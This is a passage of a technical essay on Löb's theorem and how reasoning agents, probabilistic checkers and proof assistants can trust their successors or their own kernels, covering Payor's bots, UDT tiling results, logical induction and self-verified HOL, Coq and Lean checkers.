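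Call a program good if it takes the chocolate and so does every program in every line of accepted successors that starts from it. Payor's first bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y if T proves that Y is good. To accept its own copy, it needs a proof in T that

for every Y, □(Y is good) → Y is good

Some program Y refuses chocolate. For that program, the condition amounts to the consistency of T, so the bot rejects its copy.

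Payor then replaces "good" with a property that I shall call certified. A program is certified if it takes the chocolate and, for every Y that it accepts, T proves that Y is certified. The definition refers to itself only inside a □, so Gödel's technique makes it precise. The new bot accepts Y if T proves that Y is certified. To accept its own copy, it needs only

for every Y, □(Y is certified) → □(Y is certified)

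This is trivially true, and the bot accepts its copy. A commenter worried that the definition might have many solutions, so that bots with different versions would reject one another. They later withdrew the objection because all the versions are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem.

T does not prove that certified programs are good. The designers have to assume that T is sound to reach that conclusion. The bot also rejects some harmless successors. For example, it rejects a program that accepts Y when it finds a proof that "Y is certified" is provable. Approving that program would require the step from □□(Y is certified) to □(Y is certified), which is another use of reflection. Payor calls the device brittle for such reasons.

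Payor's device also fails for the button. Here a program counts as certified if it presses the button or hands over to a program that T proves to be certified. A program D that never presses the button and always hands over to its own copy is then certified exactly when T proves that D is certified. This makes "D is certified" a Henkin sentence, so T proves it. D is therefore certified even though the button is never pressed. Payor's device suits goals that each program in the line has to meet, but not goals that some program has to meet eventually.

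### Assertion and belief in place of proof

The mathematician Nik Weaver responded to the obstacle by changing the notion of justification. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), he added to PA a predicate for what a rational agent may assert. He argued that if all the arithmetical theorems of such a system are true, the system in effect verifies its own soundness, and that this resolves puzzles about agents who may act only under exactly defined conditions.

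But the town needs the dam to hold, so the agent must still get from "one may assert that the town stays dry" to "the town stays dry". That step is a reflection principle for assertibility. If assertibility meets the derivability conditions, Löb's theorem blocks the step, as it does for provability. If it doesn't, the agent cannot make some inference about assertibility that it could make about proofs.

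*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) covers the same problem for knowledge and belief. Philosophers and computer scientists usually describe belief with a modal logic called KD45. Write BP for "the agent believes P". In KD45 the agent believes all theorems, believes what follows from its beliefs, and believes BP whenever it believes P. These are the three derivability conditions with B in place of □. KD45 also has an axiom that the agent does not believe a contradiction. The agent believes all theorems, so it believes this axiom. If it can also form sentences like Löb's L, then by Löb's theorem it does believe a contradiction, which conflicts with the axiom. In the same way, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. The standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, fail more directly, because they have the axiom "if the agent knows P, then P", which is the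 reflection principle itself.

A defender of these logics can ban self-referring sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", and that logicians already use self-reference when they define P as common knowledge if P is true and everyone knows that P is common knowledge. The second reply is weaker because L refers to knowledge of itself in its "if" clause, which is a negative position. The definition of common knowledge has no negative self-reference, and the usual logics of common knowledge are consistent.

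Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that knowledge is true, because dropping it would need its own philosophical defence. He relaxes other axioms instead and offers two combined logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the contradiction. An argument Richard Montague published in 1963 limits the choice of axioms to relax. Let N be the sentence "I do not know N". If the agent knew N, N would be true, and so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know N, and N is true. This proves N, so if the agent knows all theorems, it knows N, which is a contradiction. The argument does not use the second or third derivability condition, so even without them, an agent that can form N and whose logic contains the truth axiom cannot know everything its logic proves.

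The designer of the dam's agent, unlike someone designing a logic of belief, cannot choose which of the three conditions to keep, because they are facts about proofs in any theory with enough arithmetic.

### Does the obstacle matter for real systems?

No current AI system proves a theorem in PA before each action. Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. In the abstract that MIRI published, they defend the model as the best formal account available of abstract reasoning about a successor, and hope that its lessons will carry over to more realistic methods.

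A critic may also ask why a self-improving system needs proof when people manage with ordinary judgement. Defenders of the research answer that errors accumulate. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a billion rewrites will produce about a thousand failures. A 99% chance of no failures requires a risk per rewrite of about one in a hundred billion, and careful human reasoning is not that reliable. This argument applies to a system that rewrites itself a billion times, but one that does so ten times, or that can return to earlier versions, can tolerate a much higher risk per rewrite.

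Another doubt is whether the problem arises for systems whose learning procedure stays fixed while everything it learns changes, since such a system never has to approve a new version of that procedure. The usual reply is that if nobody understands what the procedure has produced, we can't rule out that parts of the result would rewrite the rest.

Proofs may still have a place in practice. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs attach a proof to each modification, and argues that progress in verification and large language models makes this worth revisiting. The checker in such a scheme need not prove its own soundness. We can use a theory stronger than the checker's to prove that the whole system keeps a certain property, just as we can use T₃ to justify trusting T₂.

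### Agents that maximise expected utility

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sets out to show that some do, and presents its results as mathematical sketches. It defines one agent as trusting another if, given the chance to modify the other, it does not prefer to do so. The other agent can be the same agent at a later time.

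Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent chooses the response that it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying on heads is worth $45 on average. An agent that decides only after seeing heads will refuse, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into one that pays. A UDT agent pays even after seeing heads, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

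In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations together. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if only outward behaviour affects its utility, because for every such policy there is an equally valuable one with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. But this agent makes all its decisions at once, so it never has to trust a decision it will make later.

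UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately and is uncertain about its other responses, so it can coordinate them poorly. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it chooses green on the other occasion is less than one in three, red has the higher expected value. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself, so a theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases.

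One of the theorems does so by assuming that individual actions from any policy at least as good as the agent's own look at least as good as the actions it actually takes. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since the agent then trusts its decisions because the theorem assumes they are good. Their main theorem uses five assumptions instead:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response does not modify the agent further. |
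| Fine-grained fairness | Rewriting a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite it, given that the agent would respond in the new way anyway. |
| Faith in joint argmax | Told only that its other response belongs to the best pair of responses, the agent expects at least the value of that pair. |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the other response which looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair. |
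| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions result. |

The theorem concludes that the agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Suppose an action m would rewrite its response to another observation.

1. By fairness, m is worth as much as pretending to do m, given that the other response is already the new one.
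2. This is at most the value of the best pair consisting of an ordinary action now and some response to the other observation.
3. By faith in joint argmax, that value is at most what the agent expects from its best ordinary action, given only that the other response belongs to the best pair.
4. By action coordination, "belongs to the best pair" can become "looks best by itself".
5. The agent already knows that it will choose the response that looks best by itself, so this condition adds nothing, and m is worth at most as much as the best ordinary action.

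The agent reaches this conclusion without predicting its other response, as Vingean reflection requires. But faith in joint argmax replaces much of the reflection used in the logical model. The agent must know, or overestimate, the value of a choice that it cannot yet identify. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. They also note that the proof requires a probability distribution that can describe itself, and that the limits on self-modification are severe. The theorem shows that an agent with this faith has no reason to rewrite itself, but not that a realistic agent can have such faith for good reasons.

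A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, addresses this gap. It first lets the agent's expectation fall short of the best pair's value by some amount ε. A self-modifying action can then beat the best ordinary action by at most ε, because the proof uses the faith assumption only once and the error does not grow. The paper then has the agent face its decision repeatedly and learn the values of the pairs from its rewards. Under conditions on how well its estimates follow those rewards, the average error over all rounds tends to zero. Large errors can still occur if they become ever rarer, so the agent may occasionally prefer to rewrite itself.

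The result still needs an assumption about how the agent's responses to different observations depend on one another. The follow-up offers two ways to drop it. The agent can settle for the best policy within a restricted class, or it can commit itself to trying every pair of responses infinitely often, though ever more rarely. The second option requires rewards that stay stable over time and does not work for an agent that decides only once. It can also be dangerous, since an agent controlling a dam would occasionally have to open all the gates.

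## A checker that claims only to be probably right

An agent that maximises expected utility needs only good enough odds that its successor is right, not a proof, and a checker could weaken its claim in the same way. Suppose it gives each sentence a rating between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. Its certificate might then be that at least 99% of the sentences it rates 0.99 or higher are true.

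This claim could describe an average, meaning that at least 99% of all sentences with such a rating are true, or it could apply case by case, meaning that a rating of 99% makes any given sentence at least 99% likely to be true. Only the case-by-case reading could replace □P → P, because a user with a single verdict wants to know about that verdict.

### A sentence that is false whenever it gets 99%

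If a program calculates the ratings, a formula of arithmetic can express them, and Gödel's technique yields a sentence φ for which T proves

φ ↔ the checker rates φ below 0.99

If the checker rates φ at 0.99 or more, φ is false. If it rates φ below 0.99, φ is true and the rating is too low. This holds for every such checker, however rarely it errs on other statements.

Suppose a checker has rated 10,000 sentences at 0.99 or more, and 9,950 of them are true. The average claim holds, since 99.5% of the sentences are true. But if φ is one of the 50 false ones, anyone who knows how φ is built can be certain that it is false despite its rating. The average doesn't show which sentences the errors fall on. Variants of φ behave in the same way, so if someone submits only those, every rating of 0.99 or more will be wrong. Bounds from testing have the same weakness, since they hold only for cases from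 the same source as the test cases.

The certificate "If the checker rates φ at 0.99 or more, then φ" can be false, whereas the certificates that PA cannot prove are true. T proves that this certificate is equivalent to φ, and φ is false if the checker rates it that highly.

Anyone can settle φ by running the checker and reading off the rating. A second checker can also rate φ correctly, because φ mentions only the first. The problem arises when a checker reasons from its own rating. If it calculates that it rates φ at 0.98, it can infer that φ is true. It should then raise the rating to nearly 1, but that makes φ false.

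### Löb's proof with error terms

In his 2013 analysis, Armstrong put ratings into Löb's proof to see where it breaks. Write Pr(Q) for the rating of Q and □_a Q for "Pr(Q) is at least 1 − a". The subscript is now a permitted error, not a length as in Critch's theorem, so □_0.01 Q means that Q has a rating of at least 99%. The three derivability conditions survive in weaker forms:

| Condition for proofs | Condition for ratings | What changes |
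|---|---|---|
| If T proves A, T proves □A | If T proves A, T proves □_c A for each c > 0 | Ratings of theorems come as close to 1 as one likes |
| □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | □_a(A → B) → (□_b A → □_(a+b) B) | Errors add up |
| □A → □□A | □_a A → □_c □_(a+b) A for all b, c > 0 | Knowledge of one's own ratings needs a margin, b |

Errors add up because B can fail only if A → B fails or A fails. The chance that both hold is therefore at least 1 − a − b, whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, it is (1 − a)(1 − b), which is slightly more. The margin in the last row means that if A has a rating of 99%, the system can be almost certain that the rating is at least 98.99%, but not necessarily that it is at least 99%.

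Now let Q be a sentence for which T proves □_0.01 Q → Q, "if Q has a rating of at least 99%, then Q". As in Löb's proof, there is a sentence L with

L ↔ (□_0.009 L → Q)

Suppose that L has a rating of at least 0.9911, an error of 0.0089.

1. T can rate the implication from L to □_0.009 L → Q with an error of 0.0001, because it is a theorem. Adding the error of L, □_0.009 L → Q has an error of at most 0.009.
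2. With a margin of 0.0001, the statement □_0.009 L has an error of at most 0.001.
3. From these two, Q has an error of at most 0.01.
4. By hypothesis, Q.

So T proves that if L has a rating of at least 0.9911, then Q. Löb's proof concludes L at this point, but T would need the same result for every rating from 0.991 upwards to do that, and the result doesn't cover ratings between 0.991 and 0.9911. A smaller margin narrows the gap, but only a margin of zero would close it.

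Another proof might still have reached Löb's conclusion. Armstrong rules this out for systems that also know that the ratings of A and ¬A sum to 1. T proves 0 ≠ 1, so it proves that 0 ≠ 1 has a rating of at least 0.999, and hence that 0 = 1 has a rating of at most 0.001. It can therefore refute "0 = 1 has a rating of at least 0.99", and a conditional with a refuted first half is provable:

□_0.01(0 = 1) → 0 = 1

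T proves this certificate without proving 0 = 1, which PA cannot do for proofs.

Much of the argument depends on the extra assumption. "A and ¬A do not both have proofs" states the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove. The law that the ratings of A and ¬A sum to 1 builds a form of consistency into the ratings from the start. Armstrong relies on other work to settle whether any system of ratings can obey this law and also describe itself.

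### Which parts of the theorem remain

If the margin could be zero, Löb's proof would go through and T would prove 0 = 1. So a system that can prove the sum law cannot also have a general principle that gives its ratings exactly. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) gives a similar result for ratings of exactly 1. Suppose it is an axiom that if A has rating 1, then "A has rating 1" also has rating 1, and let λ be equivalent to "λ does not have rating 1". If λ had rating 1, then "λ has rating 1" would too, and so would the equivalent ¬λ. But λ and ¬λ can't both have rating 1, so λ does not have rating 1, which is equivalent to λ. This argument proves λ, and whatever the system proves has rating 1, so the axiom leads to a contradiction. The principle might still be true of some system of ratings, but it can't be one of that system's axioms.

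The same condition causes problems in logics of belief. Ahrenbach avoids the principle that whoever believes P believes that they know P. Since knowledge implies belief, under this principle anyone who believes P would also believe that they believe P, and Löb's theorem would apply again.

Armstrong's counterexample does not rule out one weak version of the theorem: if T proves "if Pr(A) is greater than 0, then A", then A is true. T can show that the rating of 0 = 1 is below any positive number one names, such as 0.001 or 0.000001. It cannot combine these results into the statement that the rating is 0, much as PA can check candidate proofs one at a time but not all at once. Armstrong does not consider this version a serious flaw, because a system that can only approximate its ratings can rarely rule out a rating slightly above 0.

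A more useful relative comes from Payor. His lemma states that if T proves □(□A → A) → A, then T proves A. LessWrong's page on Löb's theorem mentions that it may allow a probabilistic version, and one follows from the first two rows of Armstrong's table. Suppose T proves

□_0.01(□_0.009 A → A) → A

1. A → (□_0.009 A → A) is a law of logic, so T can rate it with an error of 0.001.
2. If A has an error of at most 0.009, then □_0.009 A → A has an error of at most 0.01, and by hypothesis A follows. So T proves □_0.009 A → A.
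3. T can therefore rate □_0.009 A → A at 99% or more, and by hypothesis T proves A.

No step requires the system to have information about its own ratings, so the argument still works with the margin. The hypothesis is harder to satisfy than the conditions for an ordinary certificate, because confidence in the certificate for A must already be enough for A.

Armstrong concluded that identical probabilistic systems can trust one another to within an arbitrarily small bound, so an agent could trust its future copies without moving to a weaker theory. He added that this would need well-defined, computable ratings. According to LessWrong's page, the obstacle became much less important after the invention of logical induction, a computable system of ratings.

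### A hundred steps at 99%

Errors still accumulate in a checker that escapes Löb's theorem. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each rated 99%, and its conclusion depends on all of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they may not be independent, we can only say that the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the individual chances. Here that sum is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the conclusion's rating is only guaranteed to be at least 0. To guarantee 99% by the sum rule, each step could have an error of at most 0.0001. A proof in PA has no such limit on its length, because each step preserves truth.

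Unlike the errors, the margins can be kept small in total. A line of successors can choose margins of 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and so on, whose sum stays below 0.01 however long the line becomes. Armstrong's "arbitrarily small bound" concerns these margins. If the checker assigns a conjecture a probability of only 99% because it has not determined whether the conjecture is true, choosing a smaller margin does not reduce the remaining 1%.

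### Knowing one's own ratings almost exactly

The ratings Armstrong had in mind came from a draft paper by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Christiano had brought the idea to a week-long workshop, where the four spent most of their time proving that version after version could not work. A version that seemed to work emerged a day after the workshop was due to end.

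They add a symbol Pr to the language, so that sentences can mention ratings, and require the following for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1.

Pr is the symbol in the language when it appears inside the quotation marks, and the actual rating when it appears outside them. If the system rates A at 0.7, the system is certain that the rating lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.6999 and 0.7001, and within every other such interval, but it need not be certain that the rating is exactly 0.7.

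The sentence φ, "φ has a rating below 0.99", shows why the inequalities have to be strict. If the rating were below 0.99, the system would be certain of that, and hence of φ, so the rating would be 1. If the rating were above 0.99, the system would be certain that φ is false, so the rating would be 0. The rating must therefore be exactly 0.99. But a system that was certain of this exact value would be certain that φ is false, and would have to rate it at 0. Under the strict principle, the system is certain only that, for each open interval around 0.99, the rating lies in that interval. It can consistently give 99% to "my rating is a tiny bit below 0.99" and 1% to "my rating is 0.99 or a tiny bit higher".

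This removes the contradiction, but the system is still 99% confident of a falsehood about itself, because rating φ at exactly 0.99 makes φ false. Christiano and his co-authors' principle guarantees that a system can identify its own ratings to any precision short of exactness, but not that every sentence with a high rating is true.

Henkin's question about "I am provable" can also be asked about ratings. Let H be equivalent to "H has a rating above 0.99". By the same reasoning, any rating above 0.99 has to be 1, and any rating below it has to be 0. The principle therefore allows only 0, 0.99 and 1, and this argument does not determine which of them H has. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) began as an attempt to settle such sentences with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. Löb's theorem makes every Henkin sentence about proofs provable, but without a probabilistic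 version, the question remains open for ratings.

To show that suitable ratings exist, Christiano and his co-authors consider all systems of ratings that obey the laws of probability and give every theorem of T a rating of 1.

1. Take any such system, Pr, and list every true statement of the form "a < Pr(A) < b".
2. Collect all the coherent systems that are certain of everything on the list. These systems describe Pr correctly, though they may not describe themselves.
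3. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to this step from a system to a collection of systems. It yields a system that belongs to its own collection, and so describes itself correctly.

Strict inequalities also matter here because the fixed-point theorem requires that the collections not change too abruptly when the ratings shift slightly. If a rating lies strictly between a and b, so do all sufficiently close ratings, whereas a rating exactly on the boundary can leave the interval after an arbitrarily small shift.

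The non-constructive proof shows that such a system exists but not how to calculate its ratings. No program can calculate them to arbitrary precision, because it could then separate the theorems of PA from the sentences PA refutes, which no program can do. Ratings that also match arithmetical truth are even harder to obtain. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers a kind of probability that gives arithmetical truths a rating of 1. It uses Tarski's theorem to show that no arithmetically definable probability of this kind can cover all arithmetical sentences, because its definition would also define arithmetical truth.

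### Trusting tomorrow's ratings

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm whose ratings change over time and become coherent in the limit. The rating Pr_n(A) on day n acts as the price of a share that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. A program that trades these shares could profit from systematic mistakes in the prices, so the algorithm sets them such that no polynomial-time trading strategy with a limited risk of loss can earn unbounded profits. It refines the prices as a slow process of deduction supplies new theorems.

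Such a system, a logical inductor, can face a new version of φ each day. Let φ_n be equivalent to "the rating of φ_n on day n is below 0.99". The ratings of these sentences tend to 0.99. If the rating, which is also the price of a share in the sentence, were noticeably lower, traders would buy, and if it were noticeably higher, they would sell. It ends up so close to 0.99 that no efficient trader can predict which side of 0.99 it will be on, and the proportion of true sentences in the sequence repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 99%. The inductor does well on this average, but φ_n is still false on every day when its rating is 0.99 or more.

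What an inductor expects of its later ratings is the subject of the self-trust theorem. Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be a sequence of sentences that a program can write out efficiently, and let f(n) be a later day than n. For a threshold p,

E_n[ 1(A_n) · Ind_δ(Pr_f(n)(A_n) > p) ] ≳ p · E_n[ Ind_δ(Pr_f(n)(A_n) > p) ]

E_n is the inductor's expected value on day n, and 1(A_n) is 1 if A_n is true and 0 if it is false. Ind_δ is a gradual test of whether the later rating exceeds p. It is 0 for ratings up to p, rises steadily to 1 at p + δ, and stays at 1 above that. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right tends to zero as n grows. With p = 0.99, the theorem means roughly that if the inductor learned today that it will later rate A_n above 99%, it would rate A_n at least 99% today.

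A sharp threshold would make this false. Let A_n be equivalent to "the rating of A_n on day f(n) is below 0.99", and count every later rating of 0.99 or more in full. A_n is false whenever the rating counts, so the left side would be about 0. The inductor gives about a 1% chance that the rating will be 0.99 or more, so the right side would be about 0.0099. Now suppose instead that the weight given to a later rating rises gradually from 0 at 0.99 to 1 at 0.991. A later rating of 0.990001 then counts for only a thousandth, both sides are close to 0, and the inequality can hold. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that, for a threshold of 0.5, an inductor gives the paradoxical sentence a very low probability if told that its later rating will be exactly 0.5, but roughly 0.5 if it learns only that the rating will be extremely close to 0.5. The inductor can therefore trust its later ratings in general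 and still recognise a case where they are bound to be wrong.

The theorem holds only in the limit. It does not give a day after which the shortfall stays below 1%, and it guarantees nothing about a single sentence on a given day. It is also weak when the inductor expects high ratings to be very rare, because a small shortfall can then be as large as the entire right side. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical, partly because the known bounds on its speed of convergence are poor.

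An inductor that works with PA also learns to give high ratings to limited claims of PA's consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's rating of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" tends to 1. A program that assumes consistency until someone finds a contradiction would do as well on this test. But when a program can efficiently list a series of inconsistent theories, the inductor also learns to give low ratings to their consistency, often long before anyone finds the contradictions. Its rating of the full statement that PA is consistent tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes that statement. Its rating of □⊥ → ⊥, the instance of reflection that PA cannot prove, therefore does not tend to 1.

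### Reasons that can be withdrawn

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, suggest a form of self-trust that does not use a conditional. They look for a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess at the statement's probability. A new argument can undermine an earlier one, which cannot happen with proofs.

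One example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is prime, there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N, which grows without limit, so the conjecture is almost certainly true. The same argument predicts infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime. But one of x and x + 1 is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. A good estimator drops its earlier guess once someone points this out.

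An estimator that trusts itself should raise its estimate of X when it learns that an argument for X exists, even before seeing the argument. Christiano and colleagues think Löb's theorem does not seem to forbid this. The estimator treats the existence of an argument as a reason to believe X, but it doesn't accept the material implication "if such an argument exists, then X is true". In the example of x and x + 1, such an argument exists and its conclusion is false, so the estimator shouldn't accept the implication. Löb's proof uses □S → S as a permanent premise, and a reason that later arguments can cancel does not supply one.

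They sketch how an estimator of this kind might come to believe that ZFC is consistent:

1. For each finite set of its axioms, ZFC proves that the set is consistent. ZFC also proves that all these proofs exist.
2. An estimator that trusts itself takes the existence of the proofs as sufficient reason, and considers every finite set almost surely consistent.
3. There are only countably many finite sets, so it is almost sure that all of them are consistent.
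4. A contradiction in ZFC would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC is almost surely consistent.

The third step requires a probability of 1 for each set, because at 99.99% each, the errors over infinitely many sets would add up without limit. A heuristic argument on the other side is that ZFC has infinitely many possible proofs, and if each had some independent chance of ending in a contradiction, one almost certainly would. Nobody has worked out the details that determine how an estimator should weigh the two arguments. Christiano and colleagues call this part of their paper speculative, and they know of no estimator that meets even their basic requirements.

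*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops one such requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates of some quantity were usually 5 too high, it should already have subtracted 5. The paper defines a subjective and an objective version of this requirement. The subjective version concerns the estimator's predictions of its own outputs, much as a logical inductor's rating today matches its prediction of its later rating. The objective version concerns the average error over a known distribution of cases, so an estimator can meet it and still be wrong about a particular sentence such as φ.

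## Proof assistants verified with themselves

Mathematicians and engineers can use a proof assistant to check their proofs. In most proof assistants, including Lean, a small kernel checks every proof, so a false theorem can get through because of a mistake in the kernel but not because of one elsewhere in the system. Several groups have therefore used a proof assistant to verify a kernel for its own logic, which seems to be what Löb's theorem rules out.

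### Two halves of a certificate

Let T be the kernel's logic, and let Acc(P) mean "the kernel accepts a proof of P". A user wants to know that Acc(P) → P for every P. This follows from two claims:

- **Acc(P) → □P:** whatever the kernel accepts has a proof in T.
- **□P → P:** whatever has a proof in T is true.

The claim Acc(P) → □P is about the program, and it fails if the code accepts an invalid proof step. The claim □P → P is T's reflection principle, which does not involve the program.

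T can prove Acc(P) → □P for all P at once, because the conclusion is only that P has a proof. The argument goes through the kernel's code and shows that every step it allows applies one of T's rules. A full certificate would also have to establish Acc(P) → P, meaning that whatever the kernel accepts is true. If T proves that the kernel accepts every correct proof, so that □P → Acc(P), then any proof in T of Acc(P) → P also yields □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only if it already proves P.

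### HOL Light, with less infinity or more

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison of Intel verified a detailed model of the kernel of HOL Light. The kernel is about 400 lines of OCaml code. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which has variables for functions, functions of functions and so on. Every expression has a type. The basic types are bool, which contains the two truth values, and ind, an unspecified collection of individuals. For any two types there is also a type of functions from one to the other.

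Gödel's second theorem prevented Harrison from proving in HOL that HOL is consistent, so he proved two related results. For one, he dropped the axiom of infinity, which states that the type ind has infinitely many members. One can then interpret ind as a set with one member and bool as a set with two. There are only finitely many functions between two finite sets, so every further type is also finite. All these finite sets fit inside one infinite set. Full HOL has such a set, so it can prove that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.

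If HOL keeps the axiom of infinity, ind must be at least as large as the set of natural numbers, and the types built from it correspond to larger and larger infinite sets. HOL cannot prove that there is a single set large enough to contain them all. Harrison added an axiom stating that such a set exists, and HOL with this axiom proves that ordinary HOL is consistent. Ordinary set theory proves the axiom, so it is not an unusual assumption.

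Harrison points out that almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems have involved renaming variables, which has nothing to do with infinity. This is his answer to the objection that nobody uses HOL without infinity, and that anyone who doubts HOL will not accept HOL with a further axiom. Renaming matters because a variable in HOL consists of a name and a type, so x of type bool and x of type α, where α stands for any type, are different variables. A function that takes the x of type bool and returns the x of type α is therefore constant, and HOL proves that it gives the same result for true and false. Users may replace α with bool throughout a theorem. If the program does this without renaming anything, the two variables become one, the function returns its own argument, and the theorem becomes true = false.

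A correct kernel renames one of the variables first, and Harrison proved that HOL Light's fairly complicated renaming method works. A renaming bug leads to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so the proof for the weaker logic would have exposed such a bug.

Circularity is also a concern, because a bug in HOL Light might have let it accept a bad proof of its own correctness. Harrison thinks a bug that nobody had met elsewhere is unlikely to have affected this particular proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with a similar logic but a different internal design, which probably doesn't share such a bug.

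### From the logic down to the processor

Harrison's model left out the rules for defining new constants and types, and it simplified the behaviour of OCaml. Ramana Kumar and colleagues covered the rules for definitions and HOL Light's three axioms in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. They also verified a kernel in CakeML, a programming language designed for verified programs, and checked their work in HOL4, another proof assistant for the same logic. They made the existence of a suitable universe of sets a hypothesis of their theorems, whereas Harrison had added an axiom about a large universe. Candle, a verified implementation of HOL Light that appeared in 2022, builds on this work.

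Even a perfect proof about source code doesn't show that the machine runs that code correctly. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis verified a theorem prover called Milawa down to the machine code. They proved in HOL4 that Milawa's logic is sound and that the 2,000 lines of Lisp in its kernel are faithful to that logic. They then combined these results with their earlier verification of a Lisp runtime, the machine code that executes Lisp programs on an x86 processor. Together, the results show that Milawa, running on this runtime, prints only true theorem statements. This theorem covers both the logic and its implementation, but they proved it in HOL4, whose logic is much stronger than Milawa's.

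### Coq and Lean

In Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025) and Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof by checking its type, which often requires deciding whether two expressions, such as 2 + 2 and 4, compute to the same result. If every computation ends, the kernel can run both and compare the results.

Normalisation is the property that every computation ends. In Coq it implies consistency, because a proof of a contradiction would compute to a fully evaluated one, and no such proof exists. So if Coq is consistent, it cannot prove that its own logic has this property, by Gödel's second theorem.

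In *Coq Coq Correct!*, Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues (2020) assumed normalisation and used it to prove in Coq that a type checker for most of Coq's kernel is correct. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq*, a later paper from the same MetaCoq project, also proves completeness, which means the checker accepts everything the written rules allow. The paper describes the result as a move from a trusted code base to a "trusted theory base". Users no longer have to trust this checker's code, but they still have to trust the rules.

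Mario Carneiro worked in the opposite order for Lean, writing a complete checker before he had proved much about it. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro 2024) describes this checker, which is written in Lean and can process the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. It took 59 minutes to do so, compared with 45 for the official kernel, which is written in C++. MetaCoq's checker could not handle Coq's standard library at the time.

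Carneiro could not assume normalisation, because some computations in Lean never end. His checker instead stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls to certain functions. This does not affect Acc(P) → □P, because a checker that stops with an error has not accepted P.

While formalising Lean's rules, Carneiro also found a mistake in his own earlier proof that an expression has essentially only one type. The statement is probably true, but as of 2024 it was again unproven, and the correctness proof for the checker needs some version of it. His 2019 proof that the previous version of Lean is consistent does not depend on it. That proof relies on ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals for every n. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove they exist.

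By the final version of *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) had proved parts of the checker correct. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) reports that a large collaboration on algebraic laws ran its proofs through Lean4Lean, apparently the first project to do so.

| System | What the proof establishes | Proof carried out in | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light without infinity or definitions (Harrison) | The rules, as a model of the code applies them, are sound and consistent | HOL Light | None, but the verifying logic includes infinity |
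| HOL Light with infinity, without definitions (Harrison) | The same | HOL Light | An axiom for a larger universe of sets |
| HOL with definitions (*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*) | The logic is sound and consistent, and a CakeML kernel implements it | HOL4 | A suitable universe of sets |
| Milawa (Myreen and Davis) | The machine code prints only true theorem statements | HOL4 | None beyond HOL4's stronger logic |
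| Most of Coq's kernel (Sozeau and colleagues) | A type checker follows Coq's rules | Coq | Normalisation |
| Lean4Lean (Carneiro) | Parts of a type checker follow Lean's rules | Lean | Soundness of the rules is a separate question, which Carneiro approached through set theory with inaccessible cardinals |

Each of the six rows lists a proof that a program, or at least a part or model of it, implements its logic. The soundness of the logic depends on a stronger logic or on an assumption that the logic itself can't prove. Proving the stronger logic sound requires a still stronger one, as with PA, PA+1 and PA+2.

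### Bugs in the kernel

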